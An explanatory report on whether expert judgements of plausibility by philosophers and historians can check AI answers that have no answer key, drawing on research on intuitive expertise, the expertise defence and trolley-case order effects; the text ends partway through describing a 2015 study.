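# Using expert judgement of plausibility to check AI answers that cannot be verified

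## What a judgement of plausibility is and what it can settle

Expert judgement of plausibility is a way to check answers when no answer key exists. People trained in a field read an answer and report whether it seems like one a person could reasonably adopt. Philosophers and historians have long judged each other's work this way. The method matters for AI because AI systems now write fluent answers to questions in ethics, or about why a war broke out, and readers often have no reference answer to compare them with.

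Fluency is weak evidence that an answer is good. In *Lost in Historical Time*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading language models the Polish school-leaving examination in history, using three years of official papers with short questions and extended essays. The models scored near the maximum, but two kinds of error recurred. The models reasoned directly from a source's content where a historian would have examined the source itself, and they gave answers that belonged in a different historical setting.

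Unlike examination questions, contested historical claims have no agreed answers to mark against. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that a model's stance on a contested claim about Romanian history changed with the format of the prompt, that answers differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, and that even the best models varied across identical runs. Someone who asked only once, in one language, would not have seen these differences.

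### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Many questions don't have this difficulty. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the AI researcher Jan Leike's spectrum of tasks from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The paper's examples are identifying the objects in an image and deciding what a piece of research implies.

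Those two examples are fuzzy in different ways. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, though hardly anyone can spell out how they tell. Human judgement of the implications of research may be systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks of this sort hard to supervise. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel. According to Bowkis and colleagues, physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence, so a panel of the best physicists of 1880 would presumably have found it entirely plausible. Physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

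Philosophy mostly lacks the kind of experiments that corrected physics. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith groups philosophy with futurism and some political debate as "conceptual research", which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, and where the answer never turns up afterwards. He rates the human record of judging such work as pretty weak, citing widespread, stubborn disagreement, but he thinks human thought gives some signal. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) similarly define a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments.

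Some historical questions have clear answers, such as who signed a treaty and when. Others, such as what the signing meant, are harder to settle, and more data doesn't remove the difficulty. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), a work on digital methods in the history of science, argues that a frequency curve or a network of co-occurring words is rarely a historical claim by itself. A historian still has to decide what the pattern can count as evidence for and which rival explanations to rule out.

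We can't tell by inspecting the task whether philosophy and historical interpretation resemble spotting the bus or believing in the aether. Showing that a group's judgement is systematically flawed requires a second way to reach the answer, and the question is fuzzy because there isn't one. Expert judgement is worth something only where the field has offered regular cues and feedback to learn from.

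It is also easy to call too many tasks fuzzy. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the hard-to-verify group contains many different kinds of task. A reader's comment on the post singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify. If an answer about a seventeenth-century grain riot is unchecked only because nobody has paid for two weeks of research in the county archive, the solution is to pay for that research. People also make the opposite mistake of treating fuzzy tasks as crisp. Bowkis and colleagues note that tasks which look crisp contain many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for when testing an AI system and how to read a given transcript.

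### Baron's plausibility test

In April 2023 Richard Baron, who writes on philosophy and the standards of historical work, described what he called the plausibility test. He was discussing philosophy and history in general and mentioned AI systems only in passing. He observed that some answers can be compared directly with facts and called correct or incorrect. Others are too discursive for that, or their subject matter doesn't permit it, and there are gradations in between. For answers that can't be called correct or incorrect, Baron says an important control is to ask whether they strike experts as plausible. A plausible answer makes sense, isn't outlandish, and doesn't seriously conflict with how one thinks the world works.

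There is no algorithm for judging whether an answer is plausible. In this report, a *plausibility judgement* is an expert's immediate verdict on whether adopting an answer would be unreasonable, made without seeking or giving further justification. A *plausibility screen* is a procedure that keeps or discards AI answers according to these verdicts.

The word "immediate" can mislead, because Baron puts the test after the detailed work on evidence and reasoning, when the analyst stands back to consider the whole. He finds the same final check in the historian Geoffrey Elton's *The Practice of History*. What the detailed work reveals should influence the verdict, even though the verdict doesn't rest on it directly. Baron also insists that the judge needs the right education and experience. A screen that shows experts an answer when nobody has gone through the evidence keeps the last step of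 his procedure but drops the steps that prepare the expert for it. That may be a sensible way to save effort, but Baron's case for the test doesn't automatically apply to such a screen.

An expert's judgement of whether an answer is plausible can differ from their first impression of it. Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, separates how a thing intuitively appears from the judgement a person then makes. He uses the café wall illusion, a figure in which parallel grey lines look slanted. One person glances at it and answers that the lines aren't parallel. Another suspects a trick, compares each line with the next, and answers that they are parallel, though they still look slanted. Greve calls the ability to detect a false appearance and not judge by it "sceptical skill", and he argues that this skill can make a person's judgements reliable even if appearances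 often mislead them. Similarly, a well-written AI answer may look like good history, but an expert who has learned to distrust that look may decline to pass it. A screen therefore has to collect the expert's judgement, because their first impression might be mistaken.

### Passing without agreeing

Baron's clearest example comes from ethics. One ethicist endorses small lies to save people's feelings. A second is too committed to honesty to agree, but can see that such lies might be a sensible policy. The second ethicist therefore finds the first's answer plausible while still rejecting it. Now suppose an ethicist concludes that nobody should ever lie, even to protect someone from a potential murderer. Most people recoil from this conclusion and look for the flaw in the reasoning or premises.

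Plausibility is therefore different from agreement. A screen based on agreement would reject the white lies along with the rigid honesty, and its results would also reflect every unresolved dispute in the field.

Plausibility is also not a moderate probability of truth. An expert who gives an answer a one-in-four chance of being correct has not necessarily judged it plausible. Baron explicitly rejects this reading of "plausible", along with "possible" and "to be believed with caution". An expert can judge five rival accounts of the same revolution plausible without dividing any probability among them. A questionnaire about how likely an answer is to be right therefore measures something other than plausibility.

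Plausibility has a more complicated relation to correctness. Once experts have judged an answer correct, its plausibility hardly matters, since people have to accept correct answers whether they like them or not. If everyone expects exactly one answer to be correct, and exactly one looks plausible, judging it plausible might amount to judging it correct. The same might be true where several answers could be correct and every plausible one seems to be. But philosophy and history often leave plausible answers whose correctness nobody can determine, at least for now. Judging one of these plausible means that it is worth keeping under consideration as a useful way of looking at the matter.

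Baron avoids the word "intuition" because of its unwanted associations in philosophy, one of which is with ethical intuitionism. Ethical intuitionists hold that certain moral claims are self-evidently correct and need no direct support from argument. Like Baron's expert, they may reach their verdict only after long thought about the case, but their verdict is far stronger than the expert's. A self-evidently correct claim rules out every claim that conflicts with it, whereas a manifestly plausible claim may have rivals that are also plausible.

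An expert who judges an answer plausible is saying that it makes sense to look at some feature of the world in this way. This is a stronger claim than that the answer would help students, who sometimes benefit from a picture that experts regard as misleading, but a weaker claim than that the answer describes the world correctly. Two answers that contradict each other can therefore both pass. They can't both be right about the world, but it can be reasonable to adopt either one, as long as they aren't adopted together.

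Baron admits that this is uncomfortable. He is less bothered by conflict that falls short of contradiction, such as when two historians name different factors as the most important cause of an event. He finds conflict tolerable in the humanities partly because saying anything interesting there means offering optional interpretations that go beyond what the evidence requires. Each answer also tends to come with its own way of weighing considerations, so defenders of rival answers don't argue from a completely shared background.

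If a model defends one reading of a disputed episode on Monday and the contrary reading on Tuesday, competent experts may therefore judge both plausible. A plausibility screen could miss the instability in the Romanian study, and somebody would have to check for it separately by asking the same question several times.

The test's verdicts can also change. Baron thinks a flat denial of free will would fail, even among philosophers, until someone gave good reason to think there was no alternative. He thinks compatibilist answers, on which people can be free even if physical causes fix what they do, have better prospects, but only because people are willing, on reflection, to adjust what they meant by "free". The test filters answers without proving them right or wrong, so an answer that fails may still be correct. Kant, after all, defended something very close to the absolute ban on lying.

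### Historical accounts

In the areas of philosophy that Baron discusses, the expert compares an answer with our own attitudes and habits of thought. In history, the expert compares it with the attitudes and habits of the people under study and with what was feasible at the time. Historians do much more than establish chronology. They impute motives, identify economic and social forces, and write narratives meant to make events intelligible, and an expert can judge the plausibility of all of these.

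Baron borrows two German terms for what a good account should provide. *Erklären* is explanation in a broadly scientific sense, through causes and effects. *Verstehen* is the understanding a reader gains when the actions in the account make sense as things people would do. An expert can check an AI answer for either. If the answer attributes a rebellion to a doubling of grain prices, the mechanism may look fine, but the historian can still ask whether people in that place, with those loyalties and fears, would plausibly have responded to hunger by rebelling. If the answer tells a gripping story about a king's wounded pride, his actions may seem easy to understand, but the historian should reject the story if it depends on his having read a letter that could not have crossed Europe in time.

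An expert can misjudge an account by relying on the wrong people's sense of what is natural. Principles of motivation differ between societies, and the ones that first occur to a historian may not be the ones that moved the people in the account. Baron illustrates this with the anthropologist Laura Bohannan's attempt to explain the story of *Hamlet* to members of a west African community. An expert who asks only "would I have done that?" will pass anachronisms and reject accurate accounts of people unlike themselves. Trzoss and colleagues found language models misplacing their answers in time, so a historian on a screening panel should expect to see anachronisms.

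### What the filter adds to analysis

Baron gives three reasons why an unexplained verdict of plausibility can add something even after somebody has gone through the evidence and reasoning in detail. First, detailed analysis in the humanities can't be as conclusive as it can be in physics or chemistry, because the forms of evidence are so diverse that an analyst may overlook some of it or misread the rest. Second, analysts often need a background theory to interpret the evidence, and from inside a theory its own reading of the evidence can't look illegitimate. There may be no neutral ground from which to compare theories, but an expert can still notice that one of them keeps producing answers that make no sense, and can reject it for those results without being able to say what is wrong with it. Third, readers in the humanities legitimately want *Verstehen*, and going through an argument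 step by step is a poor way of finding out whether an account supplies it.

The reasons are not equally strong. The fallibility of analysis justifies any second check, including one by another analyst. The point about theories is stronger because it describes a fault that more analysis of the same kind would miss. But it holds only if the experts' general sense of things is independent of the theory in question, and in 1880 physicists' general sense of things included the aether. The argument from understanding seems the most secure, because a trained human reader's reaction is close to what one wants to know about.

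### Three standards for a sound answer

A screen is meant to keep *sound* answers and discard *defective* ones. It fails when experts judge a defective answer plausible (a *false pass*) or a sound answer implausible (a *false rejection*). These terms mean nothing until someone states the standard that a sound answer meets. Plausibility itself can't be that standard, because if "defective" only meant "implausible to the experts", the experts could never be wrong.

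One candidate is falsehood, which people can measure where scholars have settled the facts. *Do LLMs Rewrite History* (2026) gave evaluators the question, a summary of the account accepted by scholarly consensus, a documented revisionist version and the model's answer. An answer passes only if it reflects the core of the accepted account, avoids supporting the revisionist one, and acknowledges how serious the event was and who was involved. Even this test involves fuzzy judgements, since an answer also fails for softened language or for leaving out "essential" facts, and someone has to decide what is essential. The method also needs an accepted account, which doesn't exist for a new interpretation of a disputed event or for nearly anything in ethics.

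An answer might instead count as defective if experts would abandon it after long reflection, with all the arguments in view. This standard suits philosophy better, and Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* uses a related one, philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Nobody can observe the end of that reflection, so the nearest substitute is to observe the effect of a little of it. When two raters in the project of Cooper and colleagues differed widely over a text, they discussed it, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating while the old one stayed on file. The researchers could then test how well ratings before discussion predicted ratings afterwards. This measures whether a rating survives discussion with a colleague, which is a much weaker test than years of thought.

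The remaining standard is conformity to the norms of the discipline: whether a historian has treated the sources critically, say, or whether a philosophical objection hits the argument it is aimed at. Of the three it is the easiest to measure on fuzzy questions, because raters can work from a rubric. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,458 ratings of 951 short critiques of argumentative texts, scoring how central the attacked point was, how strong the attack was, whether its claims were correct, and so on, plus an overall mark between 0 and 1. They chose to rate arguments because they think people can judge an argument with less contention than a conclusion, especially with the surrounding debate in view. (A plausibility judgement takes in the conclusion too, which ought to be harder. What makes it feasible is how little it claims.)

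One of their texts supposedly derives an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. But the objection sounds right, and the model Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Another critique says the hidden "ought" is in the premise that all of her beliefs are true, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

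Experts don't always agree so closely, and the raters in this case had worked together on one project, with one person supplying 946 of the ratings. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports how closely three experts agreed on the quality of arguments in a set published in 2017. The rank correlation between any two of them was about 0.43 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, two experts would put about 71 to 77 of every 100 pairs of arguments in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. So conformity to norms can be measured, but with a fair amount of noise.

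Such ratings are not themselves plausibility judgements. In Cooper and colleagues' project, rating a short text took roughly 5 to 15 minutes. The ratings can serve as a standard for checking quicker verdicts, as long as one remembers that the same sort of people produce both.

Whoever runs a screen has to choose a standard before counting errors, because the standard affects which answers count as errors. For example, a careful essay defending the absolute ban on lying might meet every norm of moral philosophy. Most ethicists might still reject its conclusion on reflection, and nobody has a reference account that could show the conclusion to be false.

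## Deciding whether a field's experts have judgement worth using

After deciding what counts as a sound answer, an organiser needs to find out whether experts in the field could have learned to recognise one. That depends on whether their work offers reliable signs of the actual situation, and whether people who misread the signs ever find out. An organiser can look into both before recruiting anyone. Seniority isn't enough evidence, since in some professions people with long experience judge no better than beginners.

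### Intuition as recognition

This test comes from two psychologists, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman. Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals who make good decisions quickly, while Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they agreed most of the time.

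Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. A child recognises a dog in the same way and, like the expert, can't list the cues. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them.

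Klein found something similar in the commanders of firefighting companies. Under time pressure, they usually thought of only one option, although he and his colleagues had guessed they would compare just two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only if that failed.

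On this account, an expert who can't explain a verdict may still be responding to real cues. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't describe how they did it, but researchers identified a range of cues by taking them through particular incidents. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

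Breaking skilled recognition into parts can even make it worse. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a list of the signs visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Hospital residents did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, presumably because it disrupted a way of looking that already led them to the relevant signs.

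But recognition works only on material that resembles what the expert learned from. Chess masters who glance at a position from a real game remember it far better than novices do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Historians might similarly lose part of their advantage with AI text, because it can show the usual signs of careful scholarship without having been carefully researched.

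### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, an expert's intuition is trustworthy only if the environment contains valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Kahneman and Klein call a field a *high-validity environment* if observable cues are reliably linked to how things turn out. An experienced fire commander's feeling that a burning building will collapse deserves more trust than an experienced trader's feeling about where a share price will go next. The building probably gives early signs of collapse, but there are probably no public signs of the share's next move, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price.

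An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker counts as a high-validity environment because good players learn to identify favourable bets, although they still lose some hands that they played well.

Learning the cues takes long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighters who know ordinary house fires well may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged. Years of service are a poor measure of how much chance someone has had to learn. Larrick and Feiler point out that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them, so 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases won't produce a master diagnostician.

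The best-known case of failure comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who studied long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events. Over fifteen years, highly educated, experienced experts forecast no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because large-scale historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. They give the example that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

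Some environments give experts misleading feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment *wicked* if people are likely to develop wrong intuitions in it. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. He infected the patients he picked out, and each new case seemed to confirm a skill he didn't have.

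### Occupations with and without real expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why researchers on decision making kept finding that experts performed poorly while researchers on cognition kept finding that they performed excellently. The decision-making researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, whereas the cognition researchers had studied experts in static domains such as physics.

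In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts showed expertise. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Philosophers and historians are in neither group. Historians study traces that do not change, as photo interpreters do, but they also have to explain why people acted as they did, as clinical psychologists do.

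Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm among professionals. It's easy to miss because experts can sound the same whether or not they are skilled at the task in question. An organiser therefore needs to ask which tasks historians, for example, have had a chance to learn to do well, not just whether historians are experts.

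### Why confidence doesn't help

Experts can't reliably tell us which of their verdicts to trust. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each one well enough to predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments barely predicted performance, but he still felt the same insight into each new candidate. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

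People's confidence in a judgement often depends much more on how coherent the information is than on how good it is. Weak, repetitive evidence can therefore produce a very confident judgement. This should concern anyone screening historical narratives, because narratives are meant to be coherent.

Kahneman and Klein do say that experts can often notice when something breaks a familiar pattern, as when a doctor realises that a case fits no known category. But people have no comparable ability to inspect an intuition and tell whether it came from skill. Weather forecasters and engineers seem to know the limits of their competence better than most, but they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Experts' confidence is more informative in such fields, but an organiser also needs it least there.

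### Philosophy and history, one skill at a time

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue for judging philosophical expertise piece by piece. Some philosophers may have skills that protect them from certain mistakes, but this doesn't show that other philosophers have those skills or that the skills protect against other mistakes. The same approach suits history. The entries in this table are inferred from how people in the two fields train and work, not measured.

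| Sub-skill | Feedback the expert receives | How quickly | Likely worth of a quick verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting an invalid inference | A teacher or colleague produces a case with true premises and a false conclusion, or a formal check fails | Minutes to days | High, if the argument's premises are explicit |
| Recalling a known counterexample | Someone points to the passage in the literature, or nobody can find it | Minutes in a seminar, months from a journal referee | High within the expert's speciality |
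| Judging a thought experiment | Colleagues share the verdict or don't; nothing shows that it is correct | Minutes for agreement, never for correctness | Good as a guide to professional opinion, unknown as a guide to truth |
| Detecting anachronism | A dated document, object or early use of a word settles the matter | Minutes with a reference work, weeks in an archive | High for objects, words and institutions; lower for attitudes |
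| Imputing motive | Occasionally a letter or diary turns up; otherwise colleagues react | Years, or never | Moderate for ruling out alien motives, low for choosing between familiar ones |
| Weighing causes | Reviewers agree or object; nobody can rerun the events without one of the causes | Months for reactions, never for the outcome | Low |

Spotting anachronisms is the most promising of the historical skills. A historian who questions a reference to a newspaper in a town that had no press is noticing a broken pattern, which Kahneman and Klein think experts do well. Anyone can then look up whether the historian was right.

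Historians' judgement looks much worse when they weigh causes. Calling a cause the most important usually implies something about what would have happened without it, and the example of Hitler, Stalin and Mao shows how little anyone can say about that. Historians have the advantage over Tetlock's forecasters of knowing how events turned out, but they never see the alternative, so they can't learn from having been wrong about it.

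Knowing how events turned out can also be a handicap. In discussing verdicts about who knows what, Egler and Ross describe a bias called the curse of knowledge, in which people think of someone less well informed as sharing their own information, then judge that person worse for failing to act on it. Historians nearly always know more about what happened next than the people they study did. An unwary historian could therefore find a minister's real motive implausible merely because the policy soon failed.

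Judging thought experiments isn't a single skill either. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Does this person know the time? Egler and Ross report work that traces such verdicts to the everyday capacity for working out what other people think. They also report evidence that an emotional reaction drives the verdict that it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Each kind of verdict is open to its own errors, so a good record on cases like the clock wouldn't show that someone judges cases like the trolley well.

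An organiser's choice of standard affects these ratings. A philosopher can learn very little from colleagues' reactions about whether a verdict is true, but a great deal about whether an argument meets the norms of the discipline. Supervisors, referees and reviewers give feedback on those norms throughout a career, often in detail. If "sound" means conforming to those norms, both fields offer far better conditions for learning than if it means true.

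A plausibility judgement is a single verdict on a whole answer, but judging a whole answer usually takes several of these skills. A historian who approves an essay on a revolt may have checked its chronology expertly and its ranking of causes hardly at all, and may not be able to say which part was checked well. Fractionated expertise is therefore a bigger problem in screening answers than in auditing, where an employer can assign fraud detection to someone else.

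### The expertise defence

Philosophers have argued at length about whether their own verdicts on cases deserve trust. Experimenters had put thought experiments to ordinary undergraduates and found that irrelevant factors could shift their verdicts. Other philosophers replied with what people now call the *expertise defence*, which in its simplest form runs:

1. Philosophers have long training in philosophy.
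2. In other fields, long training improves people's judgement.
3. So philosophers' verdicts on cases are better than lay people's.

Philosophers have long training, but they spend much of it reading, writing and arguing, and few of them practise on hundreds of new cases the way chess players work through positions. In other fields, long training produces good judgement in livestock judges but not in stockbrokers. Someone who defends philosophers' judgement on the basis of their training therefore also has to claim that philosophy resembles livestock judging in the respects that matter.

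In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) point out that the defence's added premise is an empirical claim, that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes the undergraduates made. They survey the psychology of expertise and see no good reason to accept it. Good judgement develops in fields like meteorology, livestock judging and chess, where people soon learn whether they were right. Philosophers, they write, "do not receive anything like the kind of substantial feedback required". The philosopher Steve Clarke adds that every professional began as a non-philosopher, presumably with unreliable intuitions, and that defenders need to explain how those intuitions became reliable.

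The problem may be worse than this objection implies. Students who disagree with the textbook's verdict on a famous case may learn to give that verdict or leave the subject. Professionals later find that nearly all their colleagues agree with them, and are reassured. If this happens often, philosophers are partly in the position of the typhoid physician, because their training produces the agreement that seems to confirm their verdicts.

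Defenders argue in several ways that philosophy improves judgement. Kirk Ludwig thinks that philosophers' verdicts tend to come from competence with the concept alone, whereas other people's verdicts may also respond to what a sentence merely suggests. For example, a casual reader who is told that some of the ministers resigned may call the statement false on learning that they all did. Philosophers have practice in separating what the words say from what a listener would normally infer. This skill is believable, and students get decent feedback on it because a teacher can show them the difference on the spot. But it only protects against misreading the case. Two philosophers who have read the case perfectly can still disagree about whether the stopped clock gives knowledge.

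Timothy Williamson says the skill lies in how philosophers evaluate thought experiments and use them in a theory. He also argues, as Michael Devitt does most directly, that philosophers' verdicts need only be better in general. Irrelevant factors might sway philosophers as much as anyone, but their verdicts could still be right more often. That standard is reasonable for a screen, since an organiser only needs to know whether experts judge better than the available alternatives.

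However, Williamson's version supports careful verdicts more than quick ones. If the skill lies in evaluating a case and working out its consequences, an expert who reacts immediately hasn't yet used most of it. Greve, who is fairly optimistic about philosophers, calls philosophy a discipline of slow and rigorous thinking and expects few philosophers to have much expertise in getting things right intuitively. The case for consulting them is stronger if, as Baron intended, the verdict comes after someone has gone through the evidence and the reasoning.

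Greve himself argues by analogy that, since years of study improve the intuitions of mathematicians, physicists and chemists about their subjects, it would be surprising if philosophy were the one discipline where study did nothing. He imagines Arbi, whom a tribe appoints as its full-time arbitrator. She keeps records of her cases, thinks hard about them, and comes to deserve her reputation for knowing the right thing to do. The example is convincing, but an arbitrator presumably hears when a settlement breaks down, and a philosopher who writes about trolley problems gets no such feedback. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, considers the possibility that moral expertise differs in type from expertise in mathematics or chess, in which case we could learn little about it from success or failure in other fields.

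In *Why the Empirical Study of Non-philosophical Expertise Does not Undermine the Status...*, Bach gives the most detailed reply to the feedback objection. He makes three points.

The first is that the critics generalise from unrepresentative tasks. Many of the studies asked experts to predict events, and philosophers mostly aren't trying to predict anything. That seems right, but it only removes a reason to think philosophers are bad at judging cases, without giving any reason to think they are good at it.

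Bach also objects that researchers often compared experts with simple statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which the formula did better in about half, clinicians did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Bach calls the comparison inapt because no formula exists for deciding whether a lie is permissible. But Tetlock's forecasters failed to beat newspaper readers, and philosophers can be compared with newspaper readers too.

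More constructively, Bach cites research on analogy, which suggests that people can improve without direct feedback from the world by learning to see the structure of a problem beneath its surface. He imagines two students with a probability problem about sales of crude oil. One remembers a problem about soil erosion that has the same structure. The other remembers a problem about the density of crude oil, which is no help because only the subject is the same. Specialised vocabulary helps people match problems by structure. This fits philosophy well, and it supports the high ratings for spotting invalid inferences and recalling counterexamples, because both depend mostly on seeing that two arguments share a form.

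It helps less with verdicts on what is right or what counts as knowledge, because skill at applying a set of categories doesn't show that the categories are any good. Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without getting any predictions right, and Bach himself notes that students of astrology learn to sort things into the twelve signs of the zodiac.

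Robert Cummins raises a related worry by comparing intuition with a telescope. When Galileo saw mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them, and the proper response was to point it at something whose size and shape people already knew. Cummins argues that we can test intuition this way only where we have another way to find the answer, and that we then no longer need intuition. Greve replies that we can use discussion and analysis to test intuition on easy, familiar cases, then extend it in small steps to similar new ones. This test is weaker than Galileo's, because discussion is less independent of intuition than direct observation is of a telescope. An organiser can still use it, provided the hard cases are close to the easy ones.

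All these arguments infer philosophers' abilities from how expertise develops. Horvath and Wiegmann (2016) prefer to test those abilities directly, which would mean showing, among other things, that experts' verdicts on cases differ from lay people's and are better.

### Questions to answer before recruiting

Suppose an organiser has several hundred AI answers on why Naples rebelled against Spanish rule in 1647, and is considering asking historians to screen them. The organiser should be able to answer these questions by spending a few hours with a sample of the answers and talking to one or two people in the field.

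- *Which faults do we want the experts to catch?* The organiser should list them separately: a tax that didn't exist yet, a motive nobody in Naples would have had, a badly chosen main cause. "Bad history" is too broad to assess.
- *Would the fault leave a sign in the text?* An invented archive reference can look exactly like a real one. Somebody should look it up, and no panel needs to form an impression of it.
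- *When did someone in this field last discover that they had been wrong about this kind of thing, and how long did it take?* It helps to ask for an actual case. If historians can describe a misdated pamphlet that somebody caught within a week, the prospects are good. If they can only describe a thirty-year argument about causes, the prospects are poor.
- *Did the correction come from evidence or from colleagues?* Correction by colleagues is enough if the screen enforces the norms of the discipline. It isn't enough if the screen is supposed to find out what is true.
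- *Have these particular people practised this skill on this material?* A distinguished historian of modern Italy may have spent very little time with seventeenth-century tax records. Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one domain rarely transfers to another.
- *Who would do the checking otherwise?* If careful readers with a good reference work would catch the same faults, the historians' time is better spent on the faults that only they can see.

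Historians of Naples would probably judge answers about the tax well, and answers about the alien motive reasonably well. But on the main cause, the organiser should expect to learn which explanations historians currently find respectable, and should decide whether that is worth paying for.

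## How philosophers and historians performed when their judgement was tested

Researchers who test philosophers' judgement have the same problem as anyone who uses experts to screen AI answers, because nobody has the right answers to compare with. Most of them have therefore tested for consistency. If a philosopher approves of an action when she reads about it first, but disapproves when she reads about it after another case, we can tell that something besides the action influenced her verdict without knowing whether the action was right. A change caused only by the order of the cases is an *order effect*, and one caused only by the wording of the same case is a *framing effect*.

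Historians have taken part in far fewer experiments than philosophers. But researchers have watched some historians judge documents and websites, and in 1983 an eminent historian badly misjudged a set of documents in public.

### Trolley cases in two orders

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the best-known experiments on philosophers. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) compared people with graduate degrees in philosophy, academics from other fields, and people outside academia. Everyone read short moral scenarios in varying orders.

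Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people. In the case called Push, a bystander can stop the wagon by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, which kills him. In Switch, she can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. People usually judge Push to be worse. One traditional reason is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect.

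Of the philosophers, 73% gave the two actions the same rating when a Push-type case came first, compared with 54% when a Switch-type case did, although the order presumably has no bearing on whether the actions are morally equivalent. The other two groups showed order effects of similar size. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used pairs of cases about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody, and pairs that contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. Across all three kinds of case, they found no evidence that order affected philosophers' judgements less than the other groups'.

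The order of the cases also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers endorsed. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine didn't shift in this way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers are unusually good at adjusting their principles to fit verdicts they have just given, even when something irrelevant produced those verdicts. However, the results for the other principles were mixed. Order affected philosophers' views on moral luck but not on doing and allowing harm, while it affected non-philosophers' views on doing and allowing harm but not on moral luck.

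### A best case for the philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman next looked for conditions in which philosophers would do better. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialised in ethics.

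Everyone read Switch and one other trolley case. Half read Push, and the rest read Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person into the wagon's path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

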